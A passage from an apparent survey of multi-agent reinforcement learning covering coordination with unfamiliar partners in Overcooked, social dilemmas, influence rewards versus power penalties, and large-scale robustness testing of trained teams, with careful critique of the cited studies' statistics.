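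Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, trained a neural network to imitate the players, and then trained a PPO agent with that network as its partner. Sixty people recruited online each played with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation network scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits.

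The self-play agents kept to rigid habits when paired with people. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one. When a person filled the bottom pot, the agent waited for a soup from the top pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents acted as if everyone would go round in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. A clumsy human model might help by exposing the agent to a wider variety of situations, whether or not it resembles a person. They thought this unlikely, but Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence for it in *OvercookedV2*. They trained ten agents per kitchen, repeatedly paired them up, and saved every tenth state from the resulting games. Each agent then practised in self-play from these saved states. The agents never trained with one another,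 so they could not develop shared conventions.

| Kitchen | Self-play, ordinary | Cross-play, ordinary | Self-play, saved states | Cross-play, saved states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

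Much of the failure in cross-play therefore comes from states that the training partner never produces, which also cause the fragility described in earlier sections. For example, an unfamiliar partner who puts a plate on an unusual counter can stop an agent that is otherwise able to finish the soup.

Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mainly tests this kind of coverage, but their results do not rule out other causes. In Coordination Ring, the gap between self-play and cross-play fell from 118 points to 71, so more than half of it remained. The saved states also came from games with the same partners that the agents later met in the test, which a designer preparing for unknown partners would not have.

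Their new version of the environment makes private codes matter. Agents see only their surroundings, and in the new kitchens only one of them can see which recipe to cook. In one kitchen, self-play teams earned 154 points with their own partners and −55 with others, because they kept delivering the wrong soup. Saved states raised the cross-play score only to −17, and other-play raised it to 4. In another kitchen, an agent can show its partner the recipe by starting to cook it, which the partner can interpret without a code agreed on beforehand. Saved states helped much more there, raising the score from 36 to 112.

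### Unknown teammates who have made no effort to fit in

Zero-shot coordination usually assumes that the partner's designers also wanted compatible agents. Ad hoc teamwork drops this assumption. According to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Bowling and McCracken introduced the idea in 2005, and its goal is an agent that can work efficiently with unfamiliar teammates on a task they can all contribute to. The agent may learn about its teammates as they work. The paper applies the same test to language models, which can coordinate in ordinary language but have no agreed protocol.

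*PopGen* (2026) tested trained Overcooked agents with scripted partners that do only part of the job, either filling the pot or plating and serving. With a partner that filled the pot but never started it cooking, a self-play agent fetched a dish 22 times per episode on average and served nothing. With a partner that never fetched onions, the self-play agent did almost nothing, while an agent trained with the paper's method put about five onions in the pot per episode. Such a partner closely resembles a teammate with a partial fault, and the team can still finish the job only if someone takes over the missing step.

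Fictitious co-play (FCP) prepares an agent for weaker partners by training it with several self-play agents and with earlier, less skilled versions of them. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to many kitchens. Its method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), first trains partners in self-play across randomly generated kitchens and keeps their early, middle and late versions. It then trains a new agent with these partners, again across many kitchens. The agent also has to predict the next state, which requires anticipating what its partner will do.

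Seventy-three people played with CECP and five other agents in two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. CECP scored significantly higher than all five, and players rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. It had never trained in either kitchen, whereas all but one of the other agents had trained specifically for them. Everything is visible in both kitchens, and Gessler and colleagues had shown that wider coverage helps a great deal there. The result therefore does not cover tasks in which partners need a shared code, and Zhang and colleagues name OvercookedV2 as a further test.

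CECP also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled enough to add the next one. With a poorly trained partner, it walked to a fuller pot so that the team would finish at least one soup. Zhang and colleagues could predict the partner's skill level from the agent's internal state with better than chance accuracy, and the accuracy improved during the episode. This internal information about the partner resembles the beliefs about hidden hostile types in EIR-MAPPO, although CECP's training did not provide the partner's true skill level.

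Experiments still pair agents with people far less often than with other programs. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test whether cross-play rankings hold up with human partners, and plans a study with 100 people to test this. Most studies with people pair one person with one agent. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) is an exception because some of its teams have two people and one agent.

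### When a partner wants something else

Different habits can come from different preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup. An FCP agent ignores this preference and adds onions to the person's pot, which produces a worthless mixture. The paper proposes training with partners that have a range of preferences, even if those partners earn less reward.

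A partner with its own goal will not always act on it. Suppose that one member of the assembly-line team maximises

(1 − w) × team reward + w × private gain

where w is the weight on its private gain. Stopping work saves its battery, which is worth a private gain of G, and costs the team L. The partner stops if wG is larger than (1 − w)L, which happens when

w > L / (L + G)

With the team rewards from the earlier assembly-line example and G = 6, the results are as follows.

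| Arrangement | Team's loss if the partner stops | Partner stops if w is above | Team reward before | Team reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly line | 10 | 10/16 = 0.625 | 10 | 0 |
| Working separately | 2 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 8 | 6 |

The partner stops working at a lower w when the team depends on it less. When w is 0.4, the partner keeps working on the line because stopping would lose too much of the team reward, which it still values, but it stops if the agents work separately. The line then earns 10 and the separate workers earn 6. The line does worse only when w exceeds 0.625.

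This complicates Li and Dennis's argument that limiting power protects a team whatever makes a partner deviate. Limiting power does limit the loss from each deviation, and with random faults only that loss matters, because a motor fails equally often in both arrangements. But a partner that weighs its own gain against the team's reward will deviate more often if deviating does less harm. If every value of w from 0 to 1 were equally likely, the line would earn 6.25 on average and the separate workers 6.5, so the advantage of working separately would nearly disappear.

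### Social dilemmas

When every member of a group has a private gain of this kind, the group may face a social dilemma. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, define a social dilemma by three conditions: the group does better whenever a member cooperates, each member can sometimes do better for itself by defecting, and every member prefers all cooperating to all defecting. In a sequential social dilemma, agents act over many steps in a simulated world and can cooperate to varying degrees.

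Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied how such conflicts arise. In their Gathering game, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other. Agents became aggressive when apples were scarce and the beam had a large effect, and stayed more peaceful when apples were plentiful. To check that this was a real dilemma, Leibo and colleagues paired peaceful and aggressive agents in every combination and recorded each agent's reward. Most of the dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas, in which an agent gets more reward by being aggressive whatever the other does, but mutual aggression leaves both worse off. An apple was worth the same to the agent that collected it in all these environments, so a partner can become hostile because conditions have changed, even if its reward function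 has not.

Two later games have become standard tests. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted river, and an agent earns nothing while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back only if agents leave some of them on the trees. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) added a dislike of unequal rewards to the agents' incentives. Agents that disliked being ahead of others did well in public-goods games such as Cleanup. In groups of five such agents, two consistently cleaned the river. Agents that disliked being behind worked better in commons games such as Harvest, because they punished those who took too much, and a few of them were enough to stop a group from overharvesting.

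Punishment deters partners from misbehaving by giving agents more power over one another. In the version of these games that Jaques and colleagues describe, an agent loses 1 point when it fires a punishment beam, and the agent it hits loses 50. A partner that normally never fires therefore has a one-step power of about 50 over any agent in range, equal to the value of 50 apples. A power penalty would encourage agents to stay out of range, which would weaken the deterrent.

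Agents may also have learned to cooperate only with the group they know. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test suite, Melting Pot, that checks for this. The agents under test, called the focal population, first train in a game world. During the test, they share this world with a background population they have never met, and they can't learn further. The games involve 2 to 16 players and cover cooperation, competition and mixtures of the two. According to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), the tests typically mix strangers with familiar individuals. This lets an experimenter measure how a group copes with a few newcomers that have other habits or goals.

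### How much self-interest cooperation can withstand

Willis and colleagues measure the point at which selfish agents begin to cooperate. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so its new reward is

R′_i = s R_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σ_{j≠i} R_j

An agent with s = 1 gives weight only to its own reward. With s = 1/n, where n is the number of agents, it weights every agent's reward equally, as in an ordinary cooperative team. The self-interest level s* is the highest s at which all agents still prefer to cooperate.

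They estimated s* by training agents to be selfish and then lowering s in stages until the group's total reward stopped improving. With seven agents in Commons Harvest, the total was 208 at s = 0.46, 295 at 0.33 and 540 at 0.29, so they put s* between 0.29 and 0.33. For Clean Up, a version of Cleanup, they put it between 0.25 and 0.29.

These figures translate into the w of the earlier example. If the team reward is the average of all the agents' rewards and the private gain is an agent's own reward, then

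w = (ns − 1)/(n − 1)

The threshold for w is therefore about 0.18 to 0.22 in Commons Harvest and 0.13 to 0.18 in Clean Up. In both games, most of the weight has to be on the team before selfish agents learn to cooperate.

The exact thresholds are uncertain because each comes from only five training runs. In Clean Up, the comparison showing that s = 0.29 is worse than s = 0.25 has a p-value of 0.06, which is significant only because Willis and colleagues set their cut-off at 0.1. A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma, because eating a mushroom that benefits everyone makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent gains from sharing.

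The thresholds are also more informative about when a selfish group starts cooperating than about when a cooperative group stops. When Willis and colleagues instead started with agents that had only played alone, groups learned to cooperate at values of s slightly above the measured range, although more slowly. A group that already cooperates might tolerate even more self-interest before it stops cooperating, since its members start with habits that work.

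Cooperation can make a group dependent on one member. In Cleanup, one agent trained with shared rewards learned to clean the river full-time. It picked no apples, so its only reward was its share of what the others earned. If it stopped valuing their rewards, it would have an incentive to leave the river, and the apples would eventually stop growing. Similarly, when Jaques and colleagues trained agents to maximise the group's total reward in Cleanup, at least one agent earned nothing for itself in every solution that scored more than 20 points.

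### Training when the reward itself is uncertain

Designers may not know which reward an agent should expect. *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (2023) defines a robust Markov game as one that replaces each agent's reward function with a set of possible reward values in every state, and can do the same for the transitions. Zhang, Sun and colleagues studied such games in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2020). Each agent looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst reward in the set, given the other agents' policies.

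Suppose a robot can take either a job worth 2 to 10 points or one worth 5 to 6. If it trained on the midpoints, 6 and 5.5, it would choose the first. A robust robot compares the minimums, 2 and 5, and chooses the second.

This protects an agent from being wrong about its own reward, which is a different problem from a change in its partner's reward. If a delivery robot's reward changes to include saving battery, each delivery is still worth the same to its teammates, but the robot behaves differently, and they need to prepare for that. Training with a set of possible partner rewards would help only if it also worked out how the partner would act under each one.

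### Rewarding influence and penalising power

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, take an approach that seems to contradict the aim of power regularisation. They give agent k the reward

r_k = α e_k + β c_k

where e_k is its ordinary reward, c_k is its influence on the others, and α and β are weights. The influence is

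c_k = Σ_{j≠k} D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ p(a_j | s_j) ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Here it compares the probabilities of agent j's actions after k's actual action with their average over all the actions k might have taken. If j would go left half the time on average, but goes left 90% of the time after k's signal, k's influence is 0.53 bits. The average of this influence over k's actions is the mutual information between the two agents' actions.

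These are the group's total rewards in the two games, with five agents.

| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, with a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat ordinary training in both games, but none was best in both. Jaques and colleagues used the best settings from a search and excluded Harvest runs in which an agent never learned to pick apples. The exclusion was reasonable because such an agent raises the total by leaving more apples to grow back.

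In one Cleanup run, the agent with the influence reward moved only when it was going for an apple, so its teammates learned that its movement meant there were apples outside their view. In another test, an agent could eat apples or first free a teammate trapped in a box. Agents with the influence reward opened the box in 88% of episodes, because a free teammate can react to what they do, while ordinary agents never opened it.

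Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could also gain influence in uncooperative ways. They argue that influence through messages is safer, since a listener that learns only from its own reward will ignore messages that don't help it. Agents that responded more to messages earned more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But they note that this safeguard depends on repeated contact, which lets agents learn to ignore a partner that lies. If a partner's incentives changed after the others had stopped learning, they would keep responding to its messages.

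Jaques and colleagues reward influence on what other agents do, while Li and Dennis penalise influence on what other agents earn. A partner can have great power over a cook's reward without influencing the cook's actions, for example by dropping a tomato into a shared pot and ruining the soup before the cook can react. A partner can also influence which of two equally good routes an agent takes without having any power over its reward.

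They conflict when following a partner is useful but risky. Suppose an apple lies in one of two patches with equal probability, and only the partner can see which. The ego agent can follow the partner and earn 1 point, or guess and earn 0.5 on average.

| Ego agent's choice | Return | Partner's influence | Partner's power | Value after power penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the partner | 1 | 1 bit | 1 | 1 − λ |
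| Pick blindly | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The influence reward encourages the partner to signal clearly, while the power penalty discourages the ego agent from responding to those signals. With λ below 0.5, the ego agent still follows the partner, so the two methods can work together. Above 0.5, it ignores the partner and loses half the return. The methods therefore differ mainly in how far the agent should trust its partner, and this difference matters most when partners are unreliable.

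The method of Jaques and colleagues conflicts more directly with MIR3, described earlier, which penalises agents for reacting to their histories. MIR3 would penalise an agent for following its partner whether a false lead reduced the score by one point or a thousand. Jaques and colleagues did not measure power in their trained agents, and Li and Dennis did not measure influence in theirs, so their results don't show how much power influence-seeking agents acquire.

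### Changing a partner's reward after training

In nearly all of these experiments, agents have different rewards from the start. Each agent learns alongside selfish agents, so it can learn to guard its apples or punish a thief. An incentive change in Li and Dennis's sense is harsher because it comes after the other agents have learned to rely on the partner.

Among the experiments discussed here, only the one by Willis and colleagues clearly changes the reward of agents that have already learned to act together. It moves them from selfish rewards towards shared ones, and all the agents continue to learn. None of the experiments clearly starts with a team trained on a shared reward and then gives one member a private goal. Piazza and colleagues' competitive version of Predator-Prey would come close if any predator learned from the new reward. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing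 Rewards* (2026) also concerns changing rewards, and other examples may exist, since this section does not survey the whole field.

The missing experiment would be straightforward to run in Overcooked. An experimenter could train a pair on the shared reward, freeze one agent, and keep training the other with weight w on a private gain. Raising w in steps would show the weight at which the partner deviates and how much the frozen agent then loses. Repeating the test with a pair trained by PRIM would show whether a partner with less power deviates at a lower weight, as expected from the assembly-line example, and whether the frozen agent's smaller loss compensates for the earlier deviation.

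## Large-scale measurement and testing of trained teams

Most of the experiments described so far compare a few training methods on a few tasks, often under disturbances that suit one of the methods. They give only scattered evidence on whether a team that copes with one disturbance will cope with others. Researchers have therefore tested many trained teams under the same set of disturbances. They have also searched for situations in which a team fails without any disturbance.

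### Early test suites

*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt at broader testing. It applied MARLSafe to QMIX and MAPPO teams in StarCraft. One test altered the agents' observations with FGSM, another put a trained traitor in control of one unit, and a third reversed the sign of the highest 10% of rewards in each episode during training. These are the win rates in per cent on two maps where both sides had the same units.

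| Test | QMIX, 2s3z | MAPPO, 2s3z | QMIX, 11m | MAPPO, 11m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| False observations | 9.4 | 65.6 | 0 | 31.3 |
| Reversed rewards in training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One traitor | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 0 |

Each figure comes from 32 battles, so the 6.3% is two wins. The reversed rewards punished agents for damaging the enemy, and the teams learned to run away. MAPPO withstood false observations much better than QMIX but had no such advantage against a traitor.

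*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger suite of over 60 tasks. In twelve of them, several agents jointly control one simulated robot. Experimenters can disturb observations, rewards, actions or the environment, and can have a language model choose the disturbance.

### Withstanding a disturbance and recovering from it

The largest study of cooperative teams is the *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which Li and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS 2025 machine learning conference. Li and colleagues argue that earlier work often confused robustness with resilience, and they define a separate score for each:

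robustness(π) = E_u E_{s₀} [ Σ_{t ≥ 0} γ^t r_t ], while u continues

resilience(π) = E_u E_{s_u} [ Σ_{t ≥ t_u} γ^t r_t ], after u has ended

Here u is a disturbance drawn from a chosen set, s₀ is an ordinary starting state, and s_u is the state the disturbance leaves the team in at time t_u. In a power grid, for example, robustness is how well the grid performs during an earthquake, and resilience is how well it performs starting from the resulting blackout.

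Two cases with a pair of small drones show that robustness and resilience scores can diverge. In one, slightly false observations made the drones drift around their goals, but they flew accurately once the observations were correct again, so the team was resilient but not robust. In the other, the drones coped with extra obstacles but failed after the obstacles returned to normal. The recovery test started them unusually close to their goal, and one accelerated too hard and overshot.

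The resilience score partly depends on robustness, because each team starts its recovery from the state it reached under the disturbance. A team that kept hold of an object has an easier start than one that dropped it. The score does not measure how quickly a team recovers. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) defines resilience more broadly to include both absorbing a disruption and recovering from it. It compares each disrupted run with an undisrupted one and identifies when the disruption starts, when performance is lowest and when recovery ends.

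### The design of the study

Li and colleagues used 18 tasks from four simulated environments.

| Environment | Tasks | Steps per episode | What the agents control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DexHand | 6 | about 80 | Two robot hands that push, stack, throw and catch objects |
| Quads | 6 | about 1,600 | Drones that fly to goals without colliding |
| Traffic | 3 | about 1,000 | Traffic lights in a grid of streets, or cars in a convoy |
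| Voltage | 3 | about 200 | 6 to 38 solar installations that keep a power grid's voltage within limits |

They call these environments "real-world" because the environments model existing robots or use real data. But they left out the one traffic task based on an actual city, Monaco, because its agents had different kinds of observations and actions.

The three learning algorithms were MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO designed for agents with different roles. Each team faced 13 disturbances:

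- Six affected observations. They were random noise, a greedy attack and a trained attack, each applied weakly to all agents or more strongly to one.
- Six affected actions. They were random, greedy and trained policies, again applied to all agents or to one.
- One changed the environment, for example by adding obstacles. Li and colleagues sampled 50 variations and recorded the worst result.

The strength of one disturbance is unclear. In the main text, a disturbed policy replaces a single agent's own policy 20% of the time, but in the appendix, the trained policy controls that agent all the time. Some of the environmental changes also alter parts of the reward, such as the collision penalty, so a lower return may partly reflect a change in scoring.

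Li and colleagues count 82,620 experiments by multiplying 27 evaluation settings by 5 random seeds, 18 tasks and 34 training configurations. The 27 settings are one undisturbed test, 13 tests of robustness and 13 of resilience. Each experiment is therefore one measurement of a trained team, and the same arithmetic gives 5 × 18 × 34 = 3,060 trained teams. The calculation does not show how the three algorithms are counted. The whole study took about 230,000 GPU hours.

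### Does skill at cooperation bring robustness?

Teams that earned more in undisturbed play also tended to earn more during and after mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more severe.

Li and colleagues report correlations of r = 0.85 for robustness and r = 0.76 for resilience, which are easy to misread. They do not measure how closely cooperation and robustness go together. They measure how closely the strength of that link follows the severity of the disturbance. The calculation has two stages:

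1. For each disturbance, calculate the correlation between the teams' undisturbed returns and their robustness or resilience scores.
2. Compare these correlations with the percentage of performance lost under each disturbance, and calculate a second correlation.

The following figures are invented to illustrate the second stage.

| Disturbance | Change in return | Correlation between cooperation and robustness |
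|---|---|---|
| Mild | −5% | 0.9 |
| Moderate | −30% | 0.6 |
| Severe | −80% | 0.2 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.99, although a team's skill is a poor predictor of its robustness to the severe disturbance. The correlation is positive because the losses are negative numbers. Li and colleagues presumably use the same convention, since they report positive values for a link that weakens with severity. Their squared correlations imply that severity accounts for about 72% of the variation in the link for robustness and 58% for resilience.

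The correlation between teams' ordinary return and their robustness score inevitably weakens somewhat as disturbances get stronger. At zero strength, the two measures are equal, so the correlation is exactly 1. A strong correlation under mild disturbances may therefore mean only that the disturbances change very little. A disturbance that ruins every team leaves almost no differences in robustness score for skill to explain.

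The pattern was also less clear for disturbed actions, where the second-stage correlation for robustness was 0.37 and not statistically significant. It rose to 0.69 when Li and colleagues excluded MADDPG, which was unusually robust to these disturbances. MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust to false observations. Li and colleagues suggest that MADDPG benefits from the noise it adds to actions throughout training, while the policies of the other two become more deterministic.

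These correlations don't show that greater skill causes greater robustness. The teams differ because of their training settings, and one bad setting can lower both scores. If the learning rate is ten times too high, a team may learn almost nothing and do badly with or without a disturbance. A few such teams could produce a strong correlation even if skill and robustness were unrelated among the teams that learned properly. The correlations can still help with prediction. A designer who expects only mild disturbances can reasonably choose the team with the highest ordinary return, but one who expects severe disturbances has to test the teams under those conditions.

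### Robustness to one disturbance and to another

Li and colleagues also calculated the correlation between every pair of disturbances, to see whether teams that did well under one also did well under the other. Correlations were lower when the two disturbances were of different kinds, such as false observations and altered actions, or when one affected a single agent and the other affected all agents.

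Li and colleagues call such disturbances "uncorrelated", but their tests show only that the correlations are lower, not that they are zero. They also seem to have counted each pair of disturbances twice, because thirteen disturbances form 78 distinct pairs, while the reported degrees of freedom imply 156 data points. Counting each pair once would roughly halve the test statistics. The difference between kinds of disturbance would still be significant (F would fall from 9.53 to about 4.7 for robustness), but the difference between disturbing one agent and disturbing all agents probably would not be (F is only 4.36 before the correction).

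These teams had ordinary training, so the correlations do not directly test whether a defence carries over to a new disturbance. Li and colleagues cite M3DDPG, which trains against small changes to every agent's actions but fails when one agent's actions change a lot. They also cite EIR-MAPPO, which they say withstands bad actions but not false observations. That is hard to reconcile with the original experiments, in which EIR-MAPPO withstood noisy observations. A clearer example is WALL, which withstood the Wolfpack attack but lost most of its battles on some maps when a teammate was disabled.

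### The effect of training settings

The evidence on training settings better supports causal conclusions, because Li and colleagues changed one setting at a time from a common default. In half of the 18 tasks, these settings had a larger effect than the choice of algorithm.

With parameter sharing, all agents use the same neural network. This often reduced cooperation, robustness and resilience, especially when agents had different roles. In the Traffic tasks, where the agents are alike, sharing helped as part of the best combination of settings. In a follow-up with MAPPO on standard benchmarks, the effect of sharing also depended on the task. The follow-up results are returns without disturbances, averaged over five seeds.

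| Task | With sharing | Without sharing |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 3m | 18.62 | 11.58 |
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 28.74 | 25.21 |
| Particle environment, Spread | −27.56 | −27.25 |
| Simulated robot, Ant | 12,256 | 17,261 |
| Simulated robot, HalfCheetah | 19,273 | 28,280 |

Li and colleagues suggest that sharing also makes a team more vulnerable because every agent has the same weaknesses, but they did not test this explanation separately.

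Actor-critic teams did better when the critic learned faster than the actor. A faster critic can keep its estimates up to date as the policy changes. This effect was among the most consistent, and it persisted when Li and colleagues analysed combinations of settings. Two of their other recommendations, using the Leaky ReLU activation function and switching off generalised advantage estimation (a common way of calculating PPO's advantages), each helped when applied alone but had negative weights in the analysis of combinations.

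Early stopping here means saving the version of a team that had the highest sum of cooperation, robustness and resilience scores during training, instead of the last version. It improved the three scores by 2.85%, 13.62% and 2.48% on average. Robustness can change after the ordinary return has levelled off, so the choice of version matters. But picking the best of several noisy measurements produces an apparent gain even when nothing has improved. On average, the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions would appear about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is. Li and colleagues do not mention retesting the chosen versions on fresh episodes, which would remove this bias.

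The significance tests for these settings probably also overstate certainty. Most use 162 pairs, which matches 18 tasks × 3 algorithms × 3 scores, but the three scores come from the same team, so they are not independent.

Finally, Li and colleagues selected the best settings for each task. This raised cooperation by 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34% on average. For single settings, they measure such changes relative to what default training had achieved:

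(new return − default return) / (default return − untrained return)

If the averages use the same scale, a team that earns 20 points untrained and 100 after default training would earn about 142 after a 52.60% gain. The gains are probably overstated, because Li and colleagues chose the settings using the same scores they reported. In a somewhat more independent test, they applied the chosen settings to ERNIE, the defence that penalises strong reactions to small changes in observations, and its scores rose by 89.43%, 65.83% and 82.96%.

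Gains of this size also matter when comparing defences. If researchers tune their own method carefully but run competing methods with default settings, tuning alone could produce a large difference in results.

### DisQ: failures without a fault or an attack

All 13 disturbances come from outside the team's trained behaviour. Gross and colleagues instead test undisturbed teams from different starting positions. Running every possible start would take too long, so their method, DisQ (for "disagreeing Q-values"), uses the agents' value estimates to choose which to test.

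Each agent i has a highest Q-value, Q_i^max(s), which is the return it expects from its best action in state s. Because the agents share a reward, these expectations should be similar. DisQ adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

D(s) = Σ_{i<j} | Q_i^max(s) − Q_j^max(s) |

A state has a Q-value gap if D(s) exceeds a threshold λ. If one agent expects a return of 100 and the other expects 20, D is 80. The agents share one return, so at least one of them is wrong, and the starting state is worth testing if λ is below 80. Adding a third agent that expects 60 would raise D to 160, the sum of the pairwise differences (80 + 40 + 40). Because the scale of D depends on the team, Gross and colleagues set λ separately for each team. They run 25 episodes and choose λ so that D is below it for about 90% of the starting states.

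DisQ accepts or rejects a start with only one calculation per agent and no simulation. It cannot be used directly on MAPPO teams, whose policies do not produce Q-values. VDN and QMIX teams would also need a different measure, because their individual values only have to combine into the team's return and need not agree with one another.

### Gains over random and genetic search

Gross and colleagues tested teams trained by deep Q-learning, with either one network shared by all agents or a separate network for each. Teams of two to six agents played Simple Spread, the cooperative navigation task described earlier. In Speaker Listener, one agent tells another which landmark to approach. In Coin Collector, two agents gather coins, and in Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights zombies while a wizard heals the knight.

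They added DisQ to random search and to genetic search, which repeatedly combines and alters the starting positions that gave the lowest rewards. A test counted as a failure if its reward was within roughly the lowest 5% of those found by random search. These are some of the failure rates, as percentages of the episodes actually run.

| Task | Networks | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
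|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener | Separate | 5.0 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
| Speaker Listener | Shared | 5.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 18.2 |
| Simple Spread, 2 agents | Separate | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 20.3 |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | Shared | 5.0 | 3.4 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| Coin Collector | Separate | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| Knight Wizard Zombies | Separate | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 5.5 |

DisQ significantly raised the failure rate of random search in ten of the 16 combinations of task, team size and network type, and significantly lowered it in one. It helped genetic search less consistently, raising the failure rate in only eight of the 16.

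DisQ's main advantage is running fewer episodes. In Speaker Listener with separate networks, genetic search found 2,691 failures in 25,000 episodes, while genetic search with DisQ found 1,008 in 4,444. DisQ is therefore most useful when simulation takes a lot of compute. Otherwise, running every candidate can uncover more failures in total.

Other testing tools have different aims. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes MASTest, which groups similar states to find more varied behaviour. Gross and colleagues point out that MASTest can assess an episode only after running it. *FairTest* (2026) searches for episodes in which a multi-agent system produces unfair results.

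### When the gap gives no warning

DisQ made no practical difference in Knight Wizard Zombies, where the agents' starting positions explain only 0.4% of the variation in reward, compared with 7.0% in Simple Spread with two agents. Between 63% and 85% of the failures in Knight Wizard Zombies showed no gap at any step, so checking throughout the episode would not have caught them either.

In two-agent Simple Spread with separate networks, 22% of failures showed a gap at the start, 60% showed one only later, and 18% never showed one. Continuous checking could catch more of these failures, but it would also raise many false alarms, because 38% of successful episodes had a gap at some point.

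DisQ also depends on accurate Q-values. With separate networks, genetic search alone found lower rewards than genetic search with DisQ in teams trained for up to 4,000 steps. Adding DisQ helped only from 8,000 steps onwards.

Even accurate estimates can differ between agents whose plans are compatible. In Speaker Listener, only the speaker knows the target at the start, so the two agents may expect different returns. Agents can also agree on the return and still fail to coordinate. In the lever game from the previous section, two agents from separate training runs would each expect 1 point, so D would be 0, but they would usually pull different levers and score nothing.

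The definition of failure has a similar limitation, because a low total reward can result from the agents choosing incompatible actions or from one of them playing badly. Gross and colleagues checked for visible signs of poor coordination, such as collisions, in two-agent Simple Spread. Collisions were more common in failures than in other episodes, but most failures involved none. With separate networks, agents collided in 47.6% of failures and 21.7% of other episodes. With a shared network, the figures were 22.1% and 15.9%.

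A low reward can also come from a difficult start. In Simple Spread, agents lose points according to their distance from the landmarks, so even a perfectly coordinated team will score badly if it starts far away. Because the threshold marks roughly the lowest 5% of each team's results, every team has failures by this definition, however well it plays. Comparing each result with the best possible return from the same start would separate difficult starts from poor play. A further test, such as replacing one agent's actions while keeping the others' policies fixed, would be needed to distinguish a coordination failure from one agent's mistake.
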